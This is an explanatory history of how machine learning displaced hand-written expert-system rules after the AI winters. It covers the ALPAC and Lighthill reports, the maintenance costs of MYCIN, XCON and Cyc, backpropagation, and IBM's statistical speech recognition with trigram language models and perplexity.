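# How Data, Cheap Storage and Computing Power Revived Machine Learning After the AI Winters

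## What were the AI winters, and what came back afterwards?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people need intelligence to do, such as reading handwriting or translating a letter. Since the 1950s researchers have used two main approaches. One is to write down what people know, as facts and rules, and have the computer apply them. The other, machine learning, is to give the computer examples and have it adjust itself until its answers match. Hand-written knowledge dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, but machine learning dominates it now.

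An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. By the usual count there were two, one in the mid-1970s and one from about 1987 into the 1990s, though dates vary by author and one historian thinks the first winter never happened. The rule-based approach that investors funded in the 1980s never regained its old standing. Machine learning took its place, first in a statistical form in the 1990s and then, from about 2012, as deep learning.

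### One task, two methods

Suppose a computer has to read handwritten digits. A scanner lays a grid of 20 by 20 dots over each digit and records how dark each dot is, so the computer receives 400 numbers between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (solid ink). It must output a digit from 0 to 9.

A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program whose behaviour comes from facts and if-then rules that people wrote down. A program for reading handwritten digits might have one rule that two closed loops, one above the other, make an 8, and another that one loop with a tail hanging from it makes a 9. These rules work on neat handwriting, but a 4 with a closed top also has a loop and a tail, so the program reads it as a 9. If the upper loop of an 8 is left slightly open, the rule for 8 no longer applies. The programmer can add a rule for each case, but a rule that correctly identifies closed 4s will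 probably cause the program to misread a few 9s.

Machine learning sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to examples, here a large pile of digit images, each with the right answer attached. Those examples are the training data. One very simple learning program computes ten scores for an image, one per digit, and answers with the digit that scores highest:

$$s_d = \sum_{i=1}^{400} w_{d,i}\,x_i$$

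Here $x_i$ is the darkness of dot $i$, and the weight $w_{d,i}$ sets how strongly ink at that dot counts for or against digit $d$. The program learns all 4,000 weights (ten digits times 400 dots) from the training images. It starts them at zero, and after each wrong answer it raises the weights connecting the inked dots to the right digit and lowers those connecting them to the digit it picked. After enough passes, the weights give the right answer for most images. A number that training adjusts in this way is called a parameter.

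This program is close to the smallest possible neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of that signal's connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The connection strengths are the network's parameters. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

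To find out whether the rules or the weights read digits better, researchers need a benchmark, meaning a shared test set and a score. The test set could be a few thousand images that neither the rule-writer nor the learning program has seen, and the score could be the percentage that each program reads correctly.

The two methods also need different resources. Writing rules takes experts' time. Learning needs examples, storage and a great deal of computation, all of which were scarce when the field was young.

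### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded about ten years of work on translating foreign documents, mostly Russian, by computer. In 1964 their joint working group appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to assess the work. The committee, ALPAC (1966), estimated the cost at about $20 million. It reported that people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower, with 29 percent lower comprehension, than when they read human translations. In a trial, correcting the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

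Looking back thirty years later, Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, put the real spending on American translation research nearer to $12–13 million and pointed out that several projects had ended before the committee reported. He still held ALPAC responsible for ending substantial US funding for some twenty years. He also quoted a statement by its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, that has aged well. Pierce wanted the government to keep paying for research on computers and language, and on a fairly large scale, because small experiments had misled people. Researchers could get to grips with real problems, he wrote, "only above a certain scale of grammar size, dictionary size, and available corpus". (A corpus is a collection of text or speech in machine-readable form.)

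In Britain, the setback came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician whom the Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the council printed alongside replies from other scientists. The volume, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), became the best-known document of the first winter. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the nervous system, but saw little point in the work that claimed to join the two, which he labelled "building robots".

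Lighthill thought that researchers had, in general, underrated what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying out sequences of actions, with ten choices at every step, faces ten billion sequences after ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. A computer ten times as fast can therefore plan only one step further in the same time. He found that the programs that did work were those into which people had put a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject. Handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach".

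Lighthill's supposed independence is open to doubt. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. That weakens the report as a verdict on a whole field. The point about detailed knowledge is better supported, since AI researchers themselves came to accept it during the 1970s.

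American funding tightened for a separate reason. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA (renamed DARPA), the Pentagon research agency that was the main funder of the big AI laboratories, from funding work without a direct military use. Haigh accepts that this hurt a few famous laboratories, but doubts that the field as a whole shrank. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the few laboratories that depended on ARPA contracts could have had a hard decade while the field grew nearly everywhere else.

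### The collapse after 1987

The boom of the 1980s relied on the approach that Lighthill had seen working. Companies tried to write down the knowledge of human experts as rules, encouraged by successes such as XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. Some start-ups sold software for building these expert systems, and others sold Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates of around $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. Governments also provided money, largely out of fear of Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing programme of its own.

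The phrase "AI winter" dates from the height of this boom. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American AI association: the military programmes would fail, every start-up would go under, the big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get any funding. McDermott said some people were calling this the AI winter, by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

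Much of it happened by the end of the 1980s. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers, overtook the Lisp machines. Buyers of expert-system software found that it came without the knowledge it needed, and that adding this knowledge and keeping it up to date was the expensive part of the job. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, and it later shifted its computing effort towards fast numerical machines. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, then fell sharply and reached its low around 1999.

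The falling price of ordinary computing badly hurt the Lisp-machine makers, but it helped anyone who wanted to fit a program to many examples.

### Why neural networks were already out of favour

Neural networks had their own winter well before this. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine with a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. It learned to recognise images in much the same way as the scoring program above. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a network with a single layer of weights between input and output can recognise only a limited range of patterns.

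In the standard example, a unit must respond when exactly one of two dots has ink. The unit responds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds some threshold $t$. With both dots blank, the sum is 0 and the unit must not respond, so $t$ cannot be negative. With one dot inked it must respond, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, which is at least $t$. But with both dots inked the unit must not respond, which requires $w_1 + w_2 \le t$. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

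One extra layer removes the difficulty. One hidden unit (a unit between input and output) responds when at least one dot has ink, another responds only when both do, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. A person can set these weights by hand for two dots, but a digit reader has thousands of connections, so training has to find the weights. This was difficult because each hidden weight influences a wrong answer along several paths, so it is not obvious which weights to change or by how much.

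Backpropagation solves this with calculus. The program runs an image through the network and measures the error $E$ at the output. Then it works backwards, one layer at a time, and uses the chain rule to compute how much $E$ would change with a small change in each weight. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

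where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the program goes on to the next image. One backward sweep gives the slope for every weight at roughly the cost of running the network forwards. Nudging 4,000 weights one at a time to see what happens would take 4,000 extra runs. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method in *Nature* in 1986. Others had found versions of it earlier, but this was the article that brought it to wide attention.

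The 1969 mathematical results applied only to single-layer networks, but the hostility extended well beyond them. Haigh attributes much of it to who controlled the field. Rosenblatt was dead by the mid-1970s, and the leaders of the big laboratories had committed their careers to manipulating symbols by rule. Neural networks disappeared from the textbooks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had met "with any degree of success".

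Neural networks soon succeeded at reading digits. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained them on handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the resulting technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Lighthill had dismissed handwriting recognition in 1972. The commercial machines came 24 years later and depended on a training method, the Postal Service's data and much cheaper computers.

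### Two revivals

AI revived before 2012, the year popular accounts often skip to after the winter, and neural networks had only a small part in that earlier revival. In 1988 Judea Pearl of UCLA published a book on what he called Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as degrees of belief and update them as observations come in. Meanwhile, language researchers took up statistical methods from IBM's speech group, which fitted its models to large collections of text. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, statistical methods for analysing sentences had entered the mainstream by about 1992 and were displacing hand-written rules. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which became standard after 1995, gave probability a central place and neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

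Neural networks were used to read cheques but stayed marginal until the 2010s. They became prominent in 2012, when AlexNet, a deep network from Hinton's group in Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep networks differ from Pearl's earlier networks, in which human experts specify which factors affect which, so a program can show the chain of reasons behind an answer. The parameters of a deep network don't correspond to identifiable pieces of knowledge.

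Machine learning's comeback began well before AlexNet in 2012. By the end of the 1990s, statistical speech recognition was transcribing continuous speech on home computers. An explanation that starts with the hardware of 2012 therefore leaves out the causes of the first half of the comeback.

### Work under other names

Much of this research did not count as AI at the time. IBM did not regard its speech work as AI. Neural-network researchers, many of them engineers, physicists or psychologists, described their work as pattern recognition or machine learning. From 1987 they had their own conference, which by the 2010s had grown much larger than the main American AI meeting. When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, few were interested. Some researchers avoided the term AI for tactical reasons.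 Senator recalls that funding proposals during the winters replaced it with terms such as "decision support".

The older work also continued. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers, although grants became harder to get, which affected graduate students. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but called it business logic. So the 1999 low in conference attendance is good evidence that the label "AI" had lost standing, but poor evidence of how much machine learning research was being done.

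Rosenblatt's machine was learning from examples in the 1950s, and backpropagation had appeared in *Nature* by 1986. Yet machine learning took over language research only in the 1990s, and most of the rest of AI only after 2012. What had changed to make this feasible? And how far can learning go on cases that are too rare for any collection of examples to cover well, such as digits in very odd handwriting?

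## Why did hand-written knowledge become so costly to extend?

The first rules of an expert system usually took little work to write. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes PUFF, a program that the group he led at Stanford University built to interpret breathing tests. The program had 55 rules and took less than 50 hours of a lung specialist's time and less than 20 weeks of programmers' work. On 150 cases not used in writing the rules, its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the group counted a match. The heavy work came later, when people wanted such programs to handle more kinds of cases and stay correct as the world changed.

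### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps its if-then rules separate from its inference engine, the program that matches those rules against the facts of a case and draws conclusions. The engine contains no knowledge of medicine or any other subject. Feigenbaum's group made PUFF's engine by removing the rules about infections from MYCIN, their earlier program for diagnosing blood infections and meningitis.

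Two of MYCIN's rules, in plain English, are:

- If the sample came from the blood, the bacteria are gram-negative (a standard dye test leaves them pink) and rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weak, then the bacteria are *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with certainty 0.6.
- If the bacteria are gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch them in hospital, then they belong to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with certainty 0.8.

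The certainty is the expert's own confidence in the rule, on a scale that ends at 1.

MYCIN works backwards from the question. To test the second rule, the engine checks its conditions one at a time. The doctor has already entered the dye result and the shape. If there is no entry about oxygen, the engine searches for other rules that could determine this, then for the facts those rules need. For the last condition, it asks the doctor whether the infection began in hospital. If the doctor asks why this matters, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply.

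When several rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainties so that the total never passes 1. Two rules with certainties $a$ and $b$ give

$$c = a + b\,(1-a),$$

so 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.76. This makes the rules depend on one another. Suppose one organism stands at 0.76 and a rival at 0.75, and an engineer adds a minor rule, quite correct in itself, that supports the rival with certainty 0.1. The rival rises to 0.775 and overtakes. So whoever adds a rule has to think about conclusions that the program was already getting right.

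The engine also cannot detect when a case lies outside its subject. If a doctor entered a patient with a broken leg, MYCIN would still prompt for information about blood cultures, because its rules cover nothing else.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Someone has to get the rules out of an expert, and Feigenbaum called that person a knowledge engineer. Most of what experts rely on is good guesses and good practice that no textbook records. They can't simply recite it, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The engineer draws it out by giving the expert many particular cases and asking what is wrong with the program's answers. The specialist who worked on PUFF was sometimes surprised or frustrated to see wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules.

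Feigenbaum wrote that "the acquisition of domain knowledge was the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs. Later authors called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that a program improves only as fast as people can extract, write down and check what experts know.

His group had run into a related problem in the 1960s. DENDRAL, their program for working out the structure of molecules from instrument readings, was becoming nearly unworkable around 1967 as they added new chemical knowledge. To make the knowledge easier to extend, they moved it into separate if-then rules, so that they could change one without reprogramming the rest.

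They also tried to get rules without an expert. META-DENDRAL took molecules of known structure and their recorded readings, generated candidate rules, and kept those the data supported. It recreated rules the group had earlier collected from chemists, and found good new ones for a family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. This was machine learning, done in the laboratory best known for hand-written rules. The method depended on chemists having a stock of recorded examples, and in the 1970s few other fields had one that a computer could read.

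### XCON and the special cases

The best record of how much work rules took over a longer period comes from XCON, which DEC used from January 1980 to check customers' orders. DEC let buyers choose from hundreds of parts, so most orders were one of a kind, and about a fifth left out something necessary. XCON added the missing parts and worked out where everything went. One of its rules was roughly: if the next module to place is a certain terminal interface, it has no panel space yet, and a suitable board has enough free slots, then check for panel space.

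XCON works forwards, repeatedly picking a rule whose conditions hold and applying it. If two rules fit and one uses all the facts the other does plus some more, XCON picks the more specific one. An engineer can therefore handle an exception by writing a longer rule and leaving the general rule alone. But the longer rule then overrides the general one wherever its conditions hold, including in orders its author never thought of.

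Its designer, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who talked of an AI winter), described its early growth in *The Formative Years* (1981). The prototype had 250 rules, took about three months to build and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts wrongly insisted that they had told him everything about two parts of the job, and he wrote those parts as fixed procedures.

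Before relying on XCON, DEC had six experts check its work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC expected the program to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. Instead, from May to December 1980, the factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes, two of which (typing errors in the order and false alarms) were not XCON's fault. That leaves roughly a quarter of all orders with a real fault in the rules or the parts data, about the same rate as in the 50 test orders, even though DEC had fixed all 12 mistakes. This was partly because orders had become more complicated. McDermott's own explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

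He was not discouraged, and so far he had reason not to be. The team had added new abilities, such as planning the floor layout of a computer room, with almost no change to the existing rules. A four-month rewrite had removed a lot of duplication. By December 1980 the program had about 850 rules.

XCON's rule base kept growing. In *R1 And Beyond*, a 1985 account from inside DEC, Stephen Polit put the total at 2,500 rules and judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's staff had needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON. The company then set up a training programme for such work, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

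After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 3,100 changed rules a year, while the program grew by an average of fewer than 900. Even if the 3,100 includes new rules, most of the changes were revisions to rules DEC had already paid for. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

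Interactions between rules probably account for some of that difficulty. When the rule set grew about eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, the number of pairs that might affect each other grew 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask so that most pairs could never interact, which helped a great deal, but someone still had to know which pairs could.

The rest of the work came from changes to DEC's catalogue, and no rule language could remove it. AT&T had the same problem. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) reported that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed nearly as fast as DEC's products, on a schedule that the people maintaining the knowledge did not control. Their program replaced most step-by-step rules with descriptions of each product, which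 the computer could check for contradictions and product engineers could read. Orders that had taken one to two weeks to reach the factory could now be sent at the push of a button.

XCON still paid for itself. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and the savings are an estimate. If they are about right, DEC saved some $8,000 for every rule it changed, which would cover a good deal of an engineer's time. Few companies had a problem worth that much. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its own program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. XCON is therefore a favourable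 example of what hand-written rules cost.

### Cyc: writing down common sense

XCON covered one company's products. Douglas Lenat left a post at Stanford in 1984 to start Cyc, a project meant to cover what everybody knows. One of his earlier programs had begun with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered such things as prime numbers, and then run out of interesting things to find. He told WIRED in the interview *CYC-O* (1994) that by 1983 almost every branch of AI was hitting the same "brick wall" because no program had common sense.

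Lenat's team began typing in common-sense knowledge by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as that people must be awake to eat, that nobody remembers events that haven't happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Almost every such statement has exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except in the dark or during heart surgery. The team therefore had to file each statement under the contexts in which it holds, and spent much of its time building hundreds of specialised contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a supermarket. It also stopped using numbers to show how certain each rule was, because when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, engineers end up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another.

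Accounts differ on how much work Lenat expected. Popular histories often give a 1986 estimate of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In his 1995 article, Lenat wrote that the 1984 plan called for a million hand-written axioms. He expected this critical mass to let the program learn the rest by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. That is the fairer target to judge him by, since he set it out himself, though he told WIRED that he had revised his first guess of a million. By 1995 the team had entered about a million axioms, which took roughly a hundred person-years.

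The project went on for decades after that. Yuxi Liu's 2025 archival history, *Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million rules (also called assertions), $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or roughly $6.70 per assertion. Each person-year cost an average of $100,000 and produced 15,000 assertions, about 60 per working day, compared with about 40 a day up to 1995. That is fast for carefully considered statements about the world, so much of the total was probably entered in bulk.

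Assertions were therefore cheap to add, and the cost of each one did not rise as the total grew. But the cost per assertion is a poor measure of the cost of common sense, because some assertions are worth far more than others. Cyc covers about a thousand occupations, and one general statement that occupations are separate unless listed otherwise saves writing a million rules such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". A badly chosen assertion can be worth nothing. Nobody could estimate how many assertions the program would need before it could cope with ordinary situations.

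### Wrong method, or too little money?

Lenat defended writing knowledge by hand on the grounds that there was no shortcut. He argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program with no knowledge has nowhere to start. One of his examples was the pair of sentences "The box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", which use different meanings of "pen". A reader needs to know the sizes of boxes and pens to tell which is which. He wrote that word statistics could not settle such cases, so people had to write the knowledge down first. In 2016, when a company called Lucid began selling Cyc's abilities, Lenat told MIT Technology Review that the general knowledge was largely done and that most of what remained belonged to specialist fields (*An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*).

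Some of this has held up badly. Language models trained on text without any hand-written axioms now routinely resolve sentences of this kind. Cyc also got about thirty times the axioms that Lenat had set as the critical mass, but learning did not take over as promised. Even in the commercial work that began around 2016, Lucid's staff started by interviewing experts and reading each client's documents, which is the same bottleneck Feigenbaum had described four decades earlier.

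The argument that Cyc was underfunded has some merit, though. Its $200 million over forty years averaged $5 million a year, very little compared with what investors spent on AI in the mid-1980s. Some of its ideas also lasted. In *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, Ramanathan Guha, an early Cyc engineer who later worked at Google, credits the project with techniques for representing context and for reasoning at scale.

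Measuring Cyc's performance on a fixed task at one million, ten million and thirty million assertions would show how much the added knowledge helped. Liu found that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks and that its known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems, data integration and information retrieval. Without such measurements, nobody outside the company could tell whether Cyc was close to its goal or getting no nearer. I would put more weight on the thirtyfold overshoot than on the modest budget, but one secretive project is thin evidence about a whole method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge and blamed Cyc's problems on its reliance on logic alone.

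### Where written rules still work

Large sets of hand-written rules survive where an authority has already decided what the rules are, as with tax software. A legislature sets and publishes the rates, thresholds and definitions, so programmers don't have to get them from an expert who can't explain them. The law changes every year, but on known dates, and millions of customers share the cost of the update. Where the law requires judgement, such as whether a trip was for business, the program prompts the user to decide.

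The business rules of banks and insurers, such as those for approving a loan or paying a claim, work for a similar reason. The company decides what counts as correct, and it can show a customer or a regulator which rule it applied. Hand-written rules also suit product configurators, because an engineer can write down a new part's constraints on the day it goes on sale, when there are no past orders for a learning system to train on.

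The administrator of a network firewall lists the traffic to let through, and a final rule blocks everything else, so unforeseen cases are handled safely, if sometimes inconveniently. Tools that search traffic for the patterns of known attacks are harder to maintain, because attackers deliberately change their methods. The people who write the patterns have to keep up, much as DEC's engineers had to keep up with the catalogue.

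Many systems now mix the two approaches, as Reid Smith (2016) noted in a lecture on decades of AI applications. Kenneth Forbus, writing for the OECD, counts knowledge graphs (large networks of linked facts about people, places and things) as a revolution under way alongside deep learning. At the height of the boom, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) were already advising builders in *Expert Systems* to choose their applications carefully. Tax and loan rules suit expert systems because people wrote them as rules to begin with. People recognise spoken words effortlessly but cannot explain how, and nobody has ever written down how to do it.

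## How did counting examples replace writing rules in speech recognition and translation?

IBM began research on speech recognition in 1972, partly because it feared running out of customers. Frederick Jelinek took charge of the new group that summer. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (automatic speech recognition and machine translation), the text of a 2009 award speech, he recalled that the company expected computers to become fast enough for everything people did with them. Somebody pointed out that recognising speech would use a great deal of computing. Only four members of the group knew anything about speech. Jelinek was an information theorist, a specialist in the mathematics of getting messages through noisy lines, and he treated speech as a message sent through such a line.

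### The noisy channel

A speaker has a string of words $W$ in mind. The voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a sound $A$, and the recogniser receives only $A$. It should pick the words that are most probable given that sound:

$$\hat W = \arg\max_W P(W\mid A) = \arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here "arg max" means the $W$ that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, $P(W\mid A) = P(A\mid W)P(W)/P(A)$. The recogniser can ignore $P(A)$ because it is the same for every $W$.

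This splits one hard question into two that can be answered from examples. The acoustic model, $P(A\mid W)$, is the probability that these words would produce this sound. The language model, $P(W)$, is the probability that anyone would say these words. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) gives the test sentence "Twenty two people are too many to speak to." The words "two", "too" and "to" sound the same, so the acoustic model scores them equally. IBM's machine spelled each one correctly because the language model gave the right word a higher probability in each place.

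### Scoring the sound

IBM's program cut a recording into hundredths of a second and replaced each slice with the closest of 200 standard sounds, so one second of speech became a string of 100 symbols. It then compared the string with a hidden Markov model of each word, which is a row of states that the speaker passes through in order. In each slice, the current state produces one of the 200 symbols according to its own probabilities, and the speaker then stays in that state or moves to the next. If the probability of staying is 0.9, the state lasts ten slices on average, but it can last longer when someone speaks slowly. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the symbols. $P(A\mid W)$ is the sum, over all routes through the states, of the probability of taking that route and producing the sound $A$.

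The program estimates these probabilities from transcribed recordings, so nobody has to write them by hand. It starts with rough guesses, works out which state probably produced each symbol, and recalculates the probabilities from those assignments. It repeats these steps until the probabilities stop changing much. Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

People still supplied some knowledge, such as a pronunciation dictionary that listed the sounds in each word. The program built a model of each word by joining the models of its sounds, so it needed much less training data. New users of IBM's 1987 system read 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes. The sentences contained only 700 different words, but the system could then recognise 20,000.

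### Counting words in threes

The language model was harder. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did. The group instead took up a suggestion from another IBM researcher, John Cocke, and used trigrams, which are sequences of three words. The program assumes that each word depends only on the two before it:

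$$P(W) \approx P(w_1,w_2)\,P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\,P(w_4\mid w_2,w_3)\cdots$$

Each factor comes from counting. If $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, then

$$f(w_3\mid w_1,w_2) = \frac{C(w_1,w_2,w_3)}{C(w_1,w_2)}.$$

If "pay the" occurs 200 times and "invoice" follows it 6 times, the estimated probability of "invoice" after "pay the" is 6/200, or 0.03. If "plumber" never follows "pay the", its estimate is zero. Since $P(W)$ is a product of these estimates, every sentence containing "pay the plumber" then has a probability of zero, however clearly the speaker says it.

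Such gaps are unavoidable. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are $5{,}000^3$, or 125 billion, possible trigrams. IBM's largest collection of text had about 100 million words, so it could contain at most 100 million different trigrams, or 0.08 percent of the total. Ten times as much text could cover at most 0.8 percent. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense like "of of the", but many are ordinary phrases, and both have a count of zero.

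The remedy is smoothing, which moves a little probability from the sequences in the corpus to the ones that are missing. IBM at first mixed the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

$$\hat P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3\mid w_1,w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3\mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

The weights $\lambda$ are zero or more and add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, if "plumber" makes up 0.0001 of the words after "the" and 0.00001 of all words, its probability after "pay the" is $0 + 0.00003 + 0.000001$, or 0.000031. The probability of "invoice" is about 0.018, nearly 600 times higher, but a recognizer can now still choose "plumber" if it is pronounced clearly enough.

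The program has to choose the weights on text it did not use for counting. On the counted text, it would put all the weight on trigrams, because every trigram there has occurred at least once.

More text therefore helps by letting the program rely on trigram counts more often. It also takes more memory, though much less than the number of possible trigrams would suggest. A 5,000-word vocabulary allows 125 billion trigrams, which would fill 125 gigabytes at one byte each, but IBM's language model for that vocabulary took 15 megabytes of disk. When the group raised the vocabulary to 20,000 words, the number of possible trigrams rose 64-fold, but the model grew only to 18 megabytes, probably because the program stored only sequences that occurred in the text.

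### Searching the possible sentences

A ten-word sentence from a 5,000-word vocabulary has about $10^{37}$ possible forms, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would defeat AI. The trigram assumption lets a program avoid checking them all. If two partly recognised sentences have reached the same point in the recording and end in the same two words, whatever comes next will change both scores by the same factor, so the program can discard the lower-scoring one. This method, called dynamic programming, makes the work grow roughly in step with the length of the sentence instead of multiplying with every word. To save time, IBM's group accepted a version that didn't always find the most probable sentence.

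### ARPA's rules and templates

ARPA started its own speech programme in 1971 and ran it as AI research. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's history *Divination Engines*, describes how this came about. Early recognisers, such as the spoken-digit recogniser Audrey that Bell Labs introduced in 1952, compared sounds with stored patterns, or templates. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, argued that matching sounds was not enough without knowledge of the language. ARPA's contractors then tried to write that knowledge down as rules for grammar and meaning.

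According to Jelinek, nearly all the recognisers in the programme combined hand-written rules with templates, and stretched or squeezed each recording to line it up with a template. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, instead used hidden Markov models in a system called Dragon. Jelinek judged Dragon clearly better than Harpy, the best of the systems using rules and templates. He gave no scores, and he was not neutral, since his employer, IBM, used the same method as the Bakers and later hired them both.

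His objection to ARPA's test is easier to check. The programme measured the difficulty of its task by the average number of words that its grammar allowed at each point. Suppose a grammar allows one word at nine points out of ten and 91 words at the tenth. The average is 10, although the recogniser hardly ever has a choice to make. IBM proposed perplexity instead:

$$PP = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_w P(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

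$H$ is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. In the example it is $0.1 \times \log_2 91 \approx 0.65$, which gives a perplexity of about 1.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser has to choose among. Jelinek put it at about 2 for ARPA's questions about ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", 7 for the artificial sentences in IBM's early tests, and 160 for the office correspondence that IBM took on next. A rule-writer can list what may come next in a small artificial language, but nobody had managed that for office letters.

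### Did IBM's recogniser work in real time?

Around 1978 the IBM group switched from artificial sentences to the company's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system adjusted to each speaker separately. Jelinek recalled promising his managers essentially real-time operation by 1984 and delivering it. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the system was reliable by 1984 but says a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence, citing a 2017 dissertation by Li.

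IBM's papers support Jelinek. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) describes a recently completed 5,000-word system that correctly recognised more than 94 percent of words in its vocabulary. IBM's website dates the paper to 1984 and the group's own later citation dates it to March 1985, but both dates fit a system that was running by the end of 1984. Jelinek (1985) also calls the system real-time in *The development of an experimental discrete dictation recognizer*, and lists its hardware as commercially available computers and array processors (machines that do the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers). The overnight runs may have been earlier experiments or tests on speech without pauses, but they were not runs of the 1984 dictation system.

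By 1987 the recogniser, which the group called Tangora after a typist who had kept up 147 words a minute for an hour, ran on a desktop IBM PC with added signal-processing cards. Averbuch and colleagues found that with a 5,000-word vocabulary it needed 0.84 seconds of computing per second of speech and got 2.9 percent of words wrong. With 20,000 words, it needed 0.94 seconds and got 5.4 percent wrong. All seven speakers worked in the group, and the test sentences contained only words in the vocabulary, so it would have made more errors in an ordinary office.

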